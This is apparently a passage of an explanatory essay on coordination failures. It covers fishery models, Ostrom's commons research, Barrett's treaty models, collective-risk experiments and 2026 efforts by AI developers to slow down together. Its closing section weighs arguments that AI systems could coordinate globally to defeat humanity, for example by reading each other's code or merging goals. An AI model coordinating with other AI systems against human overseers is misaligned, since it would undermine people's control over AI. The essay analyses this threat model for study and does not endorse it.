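| 100 | 0.9 | 89 | 0.9 | 79 | 4% |

Suppose two fishers each spend 23 days at sea, which is close to the best total. Each day earns 44, so each fisher earns 1,012. If one of them adds a 24th day, every day earns only 43. He now earns 1,032, a gain of 20, while his neighbour earns 989, a loss of 23. With a hundred fishers, nearly all the damage from an extra day falls on other people, and total effort rises almost to *A*/*b*, the level Gordon's open fishery reaches, where a day at sea earns nothing.

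The model also shows why trust is not enough. If one of two fishers keeps to 22 days, the other does best by fishing for 34. If the first fishes for 30 days, the second also does best with 30. Unlike a stag hunt, this game has only one equilibrium, so trusting each other can't move the fishers to a better one.

Having fewer people decide independently helps. If the hundred fishers formed two cooperatives, and each could hold its members to a common plan, they would keep 89 per cent of the possible return instead of 4 per cent.

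### When the stock can collapse

So far the fishers have lost only money, and they could start again next season. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom distinguishes a resource system, such as a stock of fish, from the units that people take out of it. Users can keep taking as much as the stock replaces each year, but if they take more than that on average, they shrink the stock that produces their catch.

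Imagine a bay that can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish. With *S* tonnes in the water, the stock grows by 0.4 × *S* × (1 − *S*/1,000) tonnes a year, so growth is slow when few fish are left to breed and when the bay is nearly full. Growth peaks at 100 tonnes a year when the stock is 500. Suppose the stock is at that level and the fishers take 110 tonnes a year. The stock falls by only 10 tonnes in the first year, but a smaller stock grows more slowly, so the loss gets bigger every year. After ten years 387 tonnes are left, which might look like a moderate decline, but the fishers catch the last fish in the twenty-second year.

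Fishers who can't count the fish, and who have both good and bad years, could easily miss the start of such a decline. Real stocks have also fallen a long way. Ostrom's *Reflections on the Commons* gives the example of Georges Bank, off New England, where catches dropped to a quarter of their earlier level.

How much users care about a resource's future depends on whether they expect to be there later. Ostrom contrasts village fishers, who hope their grandchildren will fish the same water, with the crews of large trawlers, who can move on when it is empty. Even patient users stop thinking about the future if they can't prevent others from destroying the resource. Dietz and Ostrom (2002) write in *The Drama of the Commons* that if you limit your use and your neighbours don't, the resource still collapses and you have also given up your share of the catch.

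The danger of collapse makes sharing a resource somewhat like a stag hunt. If joint restraint would save the stock, and people care enough about future catches, each may be willing to hold back as long as enough others do. But they need a limit to keep to and a way to find out whether others are keeping to it, and the herders on Hardin's pasture had neither.

### Two villages with rules

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared field studies of communities that had tried to make such rules for themselves. She chose small resources because they make it easier to see how people organise. Her long-lasting cases were mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of these institutions was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. She looked for what these cases had in common, then checked whether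 communities that had failed lacked it.

The anthropologist Robert Netting studied one of the successes, Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps. The villagers own their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows privately but share the forests and the high summer pastures. Records of who may use which land go back to 1224, and in 1483 the residents founded an association to regulate the shared land better.

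In Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade citizens to send more cows up the mountain in summer than they could feed in winter. Winter hay came from a family's own land, so a family could not easily raise its limit. The rule was also hard to break in secret, because the village had to count each family's cows as soon as they went up to work out its share of the cheese. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money. An outsider who bought land in the village got no right to the pastures unless the villagers decided to admit him.

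The pastures have stayed productive for centuries, and the villagers have improved them by weeding, spreading manure and building roads. The rules may not be the only reason, since late marriage and emigration also kept the number of people down until the nineteenth century.

The villagers of Törbel had known private ownership for at least five centuries and chose it for their fields, but they shared their summer pastures. Many economists believed that private ownership would by itself solve overgrazing. Netting attributes the villagers' choice to the kind of land, since shared ownership suits land that yields little per hectare, yields it unreliably, and is useful only over a large area. A family with rights to the whole pasture can send its cows wherever the grass has grown, so it is less likely to lose its grazing in a bad year than if it had only its own small strip.

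Mawelle, a fishing village in the south of Sri Lanka, also had ingenious rules, but they didn't prevent overcrowding in its fishery. Most of its fishers used beach seines, nets half a mile long that take at least eight men to haul ashore. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, and the best catches came at dawn and on one side of the bay, so the fishers put the nets in a sequence that gave each a turn at the best place and time. There were three murders in Mawelle during the two years Paul Alexander spent there, but he never saw a dispute about whose turn it was.

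The sequence shared out the fishing, but it didn't limit the number of nets. The beach could make good use of 20 to 30. Each net had eight shares, and Alexander gives the example of a man with one share and two sons. With 20 nets, his share brought in 1/160 of the yearly catch. If the sons divided it, each would get 1/320. If one of them helped to build a new net instead, each would get 1/168. Everybody else's share would fall from 1/160 to 1/168, but the sons would not bear that loss.

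A 1933 law limited the village to the nets already in use, listed in the register as 32, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and an ice factory then opened up the market for fresh fish. Prices quadrupled between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. Fishers petitioned the government four times for a limit before it agreed in 1946 to cap the number at 77. The cap worked fairly well for two decades, during which the village added only seven nets.

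In 1964 an entrepreneur, David Mahattea, persuaded his member of parliament to back new nets, and a rival faction later got the same favour from the opposition. The other fishers tried to keep the new nets out by restarting the sequence of turns before it reached the new nets. After a brawl at sea, police stayed in the village for weeks to ensure the new nets could be used. By 1971 Mawelle had about a hundred nets. Each had cost three times a household's yearly income, and the average net was used seven times that year.

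Ostrom stresses that the fishers understood what extra nets would do and had shown they could make good rules. They failed because they could not enforce a limit against neighbours who had friends in the government.

### What the lasting communities had in common

The long-lasting communities had very different rules, so Ostrom looked for general features they shared. She found eight, which she called design principles, and described the list as speculative. Each one removes a reason to stop cooperating.

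1. The community knows who may use the resource and where it ends. If outsiders can take whatever the users save, nobody has much reason to save anything.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who get more also contribute more. Badly fitting rules waste the resource, and unfair ones breed resentment. Of four neighbouring irrigation systems in Spain, only Alicante auctions its water, because it has a dam and farmers can know in advance how much they are buying. In all four, those who receive the most water pay the highest fees.
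3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. Otherwise the rules go out of date, as Mawelle's did when the price of fish rose.
4. The people who check on users are users themselves or answer to them. Without checks nobody knows whether the others are keeping the rules, and a guard whom the users can't dismiss has less reason to look.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences. A heavy fine can turn someone who broke a rule in an emergency against the whole arrangement, while habitual offenders will ignore a light one.
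6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. If every household must send one person to clean the canal for a day, someone has to decide whether a ten-year-old counts. If children count, other households will soon send theirs, and the canal will stay dirty.
7. The government at least tolerates the users' right to make rules. Otherwise anyone who dislikes a rule can go over the users' heads, as Mahattea did.
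8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation. Farmers who share a side canal have different problems from those of everyone who depends on the main canal, and rules at one level leave the problems of the other unsolved.

Theorists had found it especially hard to explain why users would check on each other. Catching a cheat takes time and can make enemies, while everyone else benefits. The simplest explanation is that under some rules, checking takes almost no effort. Where farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next farmer in line waits nearby for the current one to finish. The current farmer would like to end late and the next would like to start early, so each prevents the other from cheating by being there. Communities also reward those who catch offenders. Spanish water guards keep part of the fines, and guards in Japanese villages keep the sake that offenders hand over.

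Checking also tells a user whether others are keeping a rule, which he needs to know if he is willing to keep it as long as most others do. If he finds no cheating, he can carry on without worrying that he is the only one making a sacrifice. Ostrom compares this to the political scientist Margaret Levi's account of taxpayers, who mostly pay willingly but want to be sure that others pay too. Like stag hunters, these users cooperate if they expect others to, but they can check whether that expectation is right.

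Communities can prevent overuse without everyone following the rules all the time. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly all the villagers of Yamanaka, in Japan, knew that the others were sneaking into the shared forest at night and cutting trees they were not allowed to cut. Witnesses kept quiet because they understood how desperate people were. The villagers took only what they had to, and the forest survived. But in Shiwa, another Japanese village, a single farmer who broke a dike during a severe drought could have ruined others, so all the men patrolled the dikes together every night until the drought ended.

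### Do the principles hold up elsewhere?

Ostrom derived the principles from a small number of cases whose outcomes she already knew, so the principles needed testing on other cases. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 later studies. They coded 77 cases from these studies, recording whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether it met each principle. They also split each of three principles into two. Few studies covered every principle, so the number of cases varies from row to row.

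| Principle | Successes where the community met it | Successes where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in line with contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Someone monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
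| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government accepts users' rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Each principle was associated with a higher success rate. The difference was especially large for having monitors who answer to the users, and smallest for having several layers of organisation, where it could more easily be due to chance.

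These figures probably overstate the principles' effect. They cover only cases that researchers happened to write about, and someone who describes a thriving fishery may be inclined to find its rules sensible. Cox and colleagues followed the original researchers' judgement even when their own reading of the evidence differed. The condition of a resource can also affect which rules a community adopts. One of the studies they reviewed, on 95 community forests in India, found that forests with guards were in worse condition than those without, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forest was already in trouble.

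Some critics think the list misses the most important factor. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful groups were all communities of people who were vulnerable to one another, and that this explains why they could make and keep such rules. A study of Indonesian fisheries likewise attributed their survival to trust and legitimacy. If that is right, a group that copies the rules without having the relationships won't get the same results. Other critics object to particular principles. They argue, for example, that herders in the Sahel need boundaries loose enough to let them negotiate access as conditions change, although these critics don't want the land open to everybody.

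Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete and recommend treating the principles as factors that make success more likely. This seems a fair reading. The table doesn't show whether good monitors helped a community succeed or whether the community had them because it was already working well.

### What happens when experimenters choose the rules

Laboratory experiments can help answer this question because the experimenters decide which groups get which rules. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied people who drew repeatedly on a common pool. Each group had eight members and a return curve like the one above, so the model predicts that a group would keep about 40 per cent of the possible gain if its members acted independently.

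The experimenters then varied what the groups could do about it:

- Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but had no means of enforcing what they agreed.
- Some could not talk, but members could pay a fee to fine another member, and could do so repeatedly.
- Some could talk once and then fine each other in the rounds that followed.

Groups whose members could neither talk nor fine each other averaged about 21 per cent of the maximum yield, which is even less than the model predicts. Talking raised yields considerably, especially when groups could do it repeatedly. Fines without talk raised the average yield to about 37 per cent, but fees and fines reduced the net yield to about 9 per cent, less than groups with neither option earned. The groups that did best talked first and agreed on their own system of fines.

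The effect of talk is more surprising here than in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by leaving the better equilibrium. In the common pool, every member gains by promising restraint and then taking more, so standard theory predicts that promises will have no effect. Yet many people seem to have kept them. Fines alone may have worked poorly because people need an agreement before they can tell who deserves a fine. Without an agreement, a fine may look like an attack and provoke another fine in return.

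These results support Ostrom's view that rules and enforcement by users can work, even in groups without centuries of shared history. But the participants were students playing for modest sums. A farmer who could save his harvest by stealing water one night faces a much stronger temptation.

### Are these successes too small, stable and local?

Several researchers have questioned whether principles drawn from villages apply to anything much larger. Cox and colleagues couldn't test this because all their cases were communities. They thought some principles, such as fair sharing of costs and cheap ways to settle disputes, would plausibly carry over, but they didn't claim that communities could solve large environmental problems by themselves.

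Ostrom studied Los Angeles as well as villages. Water companies, industries and other users had pumped so much groundwater from the basins under the city that seawater threatened to ruin them. California's confusing law on water rights had encouraged each user to pump more. In three of the basins, the users negotiated settlements of their water rights and helped build a system of public and private bodies to manage the water. They went to court along the way, so the state helped, though it didn't design the solution.

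Users in the Mojave area, farther inland, had similar legal tools but failed. They tried to solve many problems across a large region through a single agency. Large pumpers quarrelled with small ones, supporters of growth quarrelled with its opponents, and they never agreed on what the problem was. They suspended their lawsuit in 1974 and did nothing afterwards to limit pumping. The comparison suggests that differences among users can be a bigger obstacle than their number.

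Ostrom's solution for large groups is to build large organisations out of small ones. Irrigators in Spain have three or four levels of organisation, and those in the Philippines have two. In *Analyzing Institutional Failures and Fragilities*, her chapter on cases that went wrong, she describes how officials in Sri Lanka repeatedly reorganised large irrigation systems without winning the farmers' cooperation. An experimental project that started with the farmers and had no fixed plan did much better in one of those systems. In terms of the model above, layers reduce the number of independent users only if each small group can make its members keep its agreements with the other groups.

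Rapid change, as in Mawelle when prices quadrupled in three years, is harder to deal with because it leaves little time to try out rules and correct them. The communities that lasted had generations to do this. Even a quick success can take years. According to *Alanya Coastal Fisheries*, net fishers near Alanya, on the Turkish coast, needed about 15 years to overcome their conflicts by marking out fishing sites, and fishers at nearby Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir never overcame theirs.

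Markets seem to make shared resources harder to manage elsewhere too. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 48 irrigation systems in south India that found less cooperation in communities with closer links to towns and markets, and another that found signs of overfishing near markets in Papua New Guinea. One likely reason is that people with other sources of income have less to lose if the shared resource fails.

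Ostrom wrote that her successful cases show that robust self-government is feasible, but obviously not that it is likely. The cases do refute the claim that users will always ruin a shared resource unless a government or a private owner takes it over.

These communities also had local advantages that are hard to reproduce. Törbel protected its pastures partly by keeping strangers off them, and the Los Angeles water users could take their disputes to a court that had authority over all of them. Everyone uses the atmosphere, so there are no outsiders to exclude, and no court has that kind of authority over every state.

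## Why is coordination harder between states and companies?

In a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the economist Scott Barrett writes that a country can do little when another breaks a treaty. It can go to the International Court of Justice, but it can't make the offender appear there, and nobody can make the offender accept a penalty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country must find it worthwhile to join and comply without a higher authority forcing it to.

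The other conditions are worse too. The world has about 200 states, which differ far more in wealth and interests than the families in the Swiss village of Törbel. The villagers could count their cows on the way up the mountain, but a government may not be able to see what happens in another country's factories. Scientists also may not know how much pollution is too much.

### The stag hunt between states

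In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz used Rousseau's hunters to explain why wars recur. He thought that neither human nature nor bad governments were enough to explain it. A hunter may understand that he will do better in the long run by hunting the deer, but he also has to consider that a companion might leave first. Sensible hunters can therefore fail because nobody can make them stay, and Waltz thought states were in the same position. His hunters have more foresight than Rousseau's, and his account is close to the modern version of the game.

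Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), applied the story to states that are all content with what they have. A policy that benefits everyone if others cooperate may bring disaster if they don't, so even these states may arm. Their weapons then frighten their neighbours, who arm in turn. Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when states lose less if others let them down, as when they can defend themselves with weapons that are of little use for attack. Similarly, in the two-hunter game, if a hunter left alone at his post got 2 instead of 0, he would need to be only half sure of his partner to stay there, instead of three-quarters sure.

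### Are large groups bound to fail?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually fail to act in their common interest unless someone compels their members to contribute or gives them a separate reward for doing so. Each member of a large group gets only a small share of what the group achieves, and the others would hardly notice if one stopped contributing. A small group is more likely to succeed, especially if one member gains so much that it would undertake the whole effort alone.

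Critics replied that the effect of size depends on what the group wants. A lighthouse costs the same however many ships use it. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued in 1988 that for goods like this, a larger group may be more likely to succeed, because it is more likely to include a few members who can and will pay. In a fishery, however, every extra user leaves less for the others.

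The theory of repeated games posed another problem for Olson. If countries meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, a threat like Trigger's to stop cooperating for good after one lapse can in theory hold together a group of any size. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, objects that countries would not carry out this threat. After a lapse, they would all be better off resuming cooperation, and their diplomats can meet and agree to do so. A country thinking of cheating can foresee this. The larger the group, the more its members would lose by punishing one offender, so threats that work between two countries may not be credible among two hundred.

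### Why do broad treaties tend to achieve little?

Barrett (1994) asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* what treaties can achieve if every country is free to stay out. In his FAO report, he works through an example with ten identical countries that can each cut pollution. If a country cuts pollution by *q* units and all ten together cut it by *Q*, that country's net benefit is 10*Q* − *q*²/8. It gains from everyone's cuts but pays only for its own, and each further unit costs it more than the last.

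1. A country acting alone gains 10 from one more unit of cuts, which costs it about *q*/4. It therefore stops at 40 units. If all ten do this, each has a net benefit of 3,800.
2. Countries that sign a treaty also count the benefit to each other. With *k* signatories, one more unit is worth 10*k* to them together, so each cuts 40*k* units. Outsiders still cut 40.
3. Countries join or leave until none of them would gain by changing its mind.

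| Signatories | Cuts by each signatory | Net benefit of each signatory | Net benefit of each outsider | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If all ten countries have signed, each gets 20,000, but a country that leaves gets 32,600. The remaining nine respond by cutting 360 units each instead of 400, but that isn't enough of a punishment to keep anyone in. The treaty shrinks until it has three members, each of which would get 4,600 whether it stayed or left. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The three members secure only 12 per cent of what the ten could gain by cooperating fully. With 200 countries, the same formulas still give three signatories,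 who would secure about 0.03 per cent of the possible gain.

Some real treaties include nearly every country. Barrett's 1998 paper uses a simpler model to explain how this can happen, in which each country either cooperates or doesn't. The model can be applied to two problems, each involving 150 countries. In the first, cooperating costs a country 149 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. In the second, cooperating costs 4 and gives every country a benefit of 3.

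| | Costs 149, brings each country 1 | Costs 4, brings each country 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's gain if all 150 cooperate | 1 | 446 |
| Gain of the other 149 if one leaves and they carry on | 0 | 443 |
| Members of a stable treaty | 150 | 2 |

In the expensive problem, the other countries gain nothing by carrying on once one has left, so their threat to give up is credible. A country that left would lose its gain of 1, so it stays. In the cheap problem, the others would each lose 443 by giving up, so the threat is not credible. They carry on, the country that left gets 447, and others leave too until only two members remain. The treaty therefore keeps all its members only in the expensive problem, where each gains just 1 from it.

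Barrett concludes in the FAO report that treaties with very many members are unlikely to require much more than the members would have done anyway. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that a treaty works. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions in 1992, before settling how much each rich country would pay for biodiversity.

Some lawyers have argued that states mostly comply with treaties out of respect for the law, so sanctions hardly matter. Barrett tests this by assuming that every signatory complies. The result barely changes, because international law doesn't require countries to sign treaties.

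The exact numbers depend on the model. With other formulas for costs and benefits, Barrett finds stable treaties of any size, from no countries to all of them, and large treaties can also be very valuable under some cost curves. He also assumes that countries are identical, whereas real countries differ and can pay each other to join. The reason for the failure carries over best. A country responsible for a small part of a problem does little harm by leaving, and the others would hurt themselves by punishing it severely.

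### Why Montreal worked better than Kyoto

Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Ten years later they agreed on the Kyoto Protocol to limit the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. By 1998 nearly every country had joined Montreal, and some delegates wanted to use it as a model for a climate agreement. But as Sunstein recalls in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the US Senate approved Montreal unanimously, while President George W. Bush could cite a 95–0 Senate vote when he rejected Kyoto.

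Payoffs explain part of the difference. Barrett estimates that a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals was worth so much to industrial countries, and cost them so little, that each would have imposed one even if no other country had. For these countries, the ozone problem was neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. The difficulty was bringing in poorer countries and keeping factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

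Montreal's negotiators solved this with money and trade. Members agreed to cover the extra costs of poorer countries, and they restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The trade restrictions made joining more like a stag hunt. Suppose that in the cheap problem above, members and outsiders refuse to trade, and each country loses 0.02 for every country it can't trade with. Staying out still saves a country 1, the cost of 4 minus its own benefit of 3. But if everyone else has joined, a country that stays out also loses 2.98 because it can't trade with the other 149. If nobody else has joined, a country loses that trade by joining. A country does better by joining once at least 100 of the other 149 have joined, so a treaty of all 150 is stable.

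Kyoto had no such penalty for staying out. Adding one would have been harder than it was for Montreal, because Montreal covered a limited set of chemicals, while making almost any product uses energy. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work for the climate might lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate, linked agreements for individual gases.

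Trade restrictions alone don't get a treaty started, because each country still has to expect enough others to join. Many treaties therefore take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them, so a country can sign without the risk of being bound alone. Barrett thinks that in most treaties this requirement helps members coordinate but doesn't deter free riders.

### What happens when nobody knows where the danger starts?

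Some dangers have a threshold. If a lake can absorb a certain amount of pollution before all its fish die, the people around it have a strong reason to stop polluting just short of that amount.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether this is enough. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, members could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account without talking to each other. If the account reached €120, they kept the rest of their money. If it did not, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it, depending on the group.

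A player who pays his fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. A player who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps, on average, €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. At the highest risk, only five of ten groups reached the target, even though players in a failed group would almost certainly lose their remaining money. One of ten groups reached it at the middle risk and none did at the lowest.

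Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let the players communicate and then made the threshold uncertain. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid five cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges weren't binding.

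In some groups the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player. If nine players have bought their share, the tenth should buy his too, because his 15 chips cost him €6 and return 75 cents, but he loses €15 if he doesn't buy them. If the others buy nothing, he should buy nothing too, because he can't reach 150 alone. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which players want to keep their pledges as long as they trust the others to do so.

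In other groups the disaster was the same, but a spinning wheel set the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 after the students had chosen. In this range each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Every chip also pays each player five cents, so a player who buys one for €1 gets back 20 cents, and the ten players together get back €2. The players are now in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would all gain if everyone bought more, but no player gains by buying one alone.

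| | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average target proposed | 152 | 166 |
| Average total pledged | 147 | 158 |
| Average total bought | 151 | 77 |
| Groups that avoided disaster | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested uncertainty about the size of the loss. When students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided disaster. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, none did. Cooperation failed because of uncertainty about the threshold, not about the size of the loss. Students even proposed higher targets when the threshold was uncertain, but 82 per cent of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

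When players know the threshold, the disaster serves as the punishment for holding back. Barrett describes this in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* as nature enforcing the agreement. This can still work with a little uncertainty. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip would still be worth buying if players knew the threshold to within 15 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested different amounts of uncertainty in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that cooperation succeeded when uncertainty was small and failed when it was large.

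The students were identical players who risked small sums and chose only once, so we can't use the results to estimate how often governments would fail to coordinate. But the results suggest that a target for limiting warming won't by itself keep countries cooperating if nobody knows what happens just beyond it.

### AI developers try to slow down together

In 2026 many people at the companies building the most advanced AI systems said the industry was moving too fast and that no company could easily slow down alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

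In July, 1,171 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement said that companies and countries were under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. A published list of names, like other public announcements, creates common knowledge better than private conversations do.

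In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments seek a global agreement, above all with China.

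The four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Yet Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, and name competition, profit and President Donald Trump's opposition as the obstacles.

Unlike states, companies can sign contracts that courts will enforce, so their agreements need not be self-enforcing. But competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop their products, which is why Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A government could also limit the pace of development, though only for companies within its reach.

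At the end of September, several developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House and promised to police themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the government and six signatories set dates for carrying it out on 3 December. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. These steps could make it easier for others to check on the companies, but none of them limits the pace of development.

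Anthropic had meanwhile slowed somewhat on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law and described what the company was already doing. It had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the next one's capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

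The delay is only partial because smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which gives others a reason to race.

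On the same day as Amodei's second essay, the heads of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Which game are the developers playing?

The reason coordination is harder between states and companies depends on whether a developer would slow down if it were certain that its rivals would. It would in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would race ahead.

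Suppose two companies each earn 50 if they move at the same pace. If only one races, it earns 80 and the other 20. Racing by either company or both carries the same risk of a disaster, which would wipe out these earnings and cost each company 100. Each company's expected payoff then depends on how large the risk is:

| What the company does | 10% risk of disaster | 30% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
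| Slows down, and so does the other | 50 | 50 |
| Races while the other slows down | 62 | 26 |
| Races, and so does the other | 35 | 5 |
| Slows down while the other races | 8 | −16 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, racing is better whatever the other company does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 17 per cent, it becomes a stag hunt, so at 30 per cent a company that trusts its rival does better by slowing down. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about which game the developers are in, even if they agree about everything else. If a company that puts the risk at 30 per cent faces one that puts it at 10, it should expect its rival to race, and its own best choice is then to race as well.

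The developers' public support for slowing down is weak evidence either way. In both columns, as in Aumann's game, a company that races does better if the other slows down, so it has a reason to call for restraint whatever it plans to do. Calls for a law are also hard to interpret, because players in a prisoner's dilemma and stag hunters who don't trust each other both want a rule that binds everyone. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, suspects a third motive. He calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the costs of such rules more easily than small ones.

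Anthropic gave something up by delaying for six weeks, so the delay is better evidence than a statement. But neither game explains it well, because in both a company should race if it expects its rivals to. A company may gain more than it loses from a short delay, as industrial countries did from the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. Anthropic gets better protection against the theft of its model, and perhaps a better reputation. If those benefits outweigh the losses, we couldn't infer from the delay whether Anthropic would accept one of a year, even if every rival did the same.

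Google's behaviour is also hard to interpret. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source, counts four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, Google kept up its pace after its leaders had endorsed slowing down. But all four came out before Anthropic announced its delay, and companies start work on such models long before release. The releases therefore don't show how Google responds when a rival slows down.

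The developers also resemble the students who didn't know the threshold. No one knows at what level of capability people would lose control of AI systems, so a company that holds back for another month lowers the risk by an unknown and perhaps small amount. Everyone shares that benefit, but the company alone bears the loss from waiting. With the limits that Amodei and OpenAI's leaders propose, all developers would know where to stop. Unlike the students' threshold, though, these limits carry no automatic loss for a company that crosses them, so someone would still have to enforce them.

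Foreign rivals complicate any agreement within one country. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies all delayed by six weeks and the Chinese companies did not, the American companies would lose about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. He also warns that a government could secretly break an agreement. Secret cheating is a danger in both games, because even a developer that would gladly slow down alongside its rivals needs to know whether they have slowed down.

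A slowdown that the companies could verify would provide better evidence. If evaluators confirmed that all the main developers had slowed down, and each kept to the slower pace without any penalty for speeding up, that would suggest a stag hunt. If some sped up once they knew the others had slowed down, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, which better information alone would not solve. The companies have promised to hire auditors to monitor the safety of models, but the auditors would provide this evidence only if they also reported how fast each company was moving.

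## Why might AI systems fail to coordinate at global scale?

AI developers find it hard to slow down together even when their leaders say they want to. The AI agents they build may one day have to reach agreements across the same companies and countries. One argument for thinking that they would struggle too goes like this:

1. Coordination fails because of the situation people are in. Each gains by defecting, or nobody can tell what the others will do, or too many people have to take part. None of this depends on human psychology.
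2. AI systems with different developers, users and goals would be in the same kinds of situation.
3. Across the world there would be a great many such systems, and no authority could make all of them keep an agreement.
4. AI systems would therefore coordinate only to a limited extent.

Many writers on the risks of AI assume that AI systems will be able to coordinate at global scale. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* points out that this coordination is a premise of Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat humanity. In an online discussion in 2023, a sceptic asked why anyone should expect AI systems to coordinate better than people do. Some answers relied on abilities people lack, such as reading each other's code or merging their goals. The others relied mostly on AI systems being very intelligent or very alike.

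### Would intelligence remove the obstacles?

AI systems may fail to coordinate even when they recognise that coordination would get them more of what they want. The players in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma already know that they would all be better off cooperating, but they can still fail to do so. Greater intelligence therefore does not guarantee that systems will find a way round whatever prevents coordination, and in Rubinstein's email game, more reasoning makes coordination less likely.

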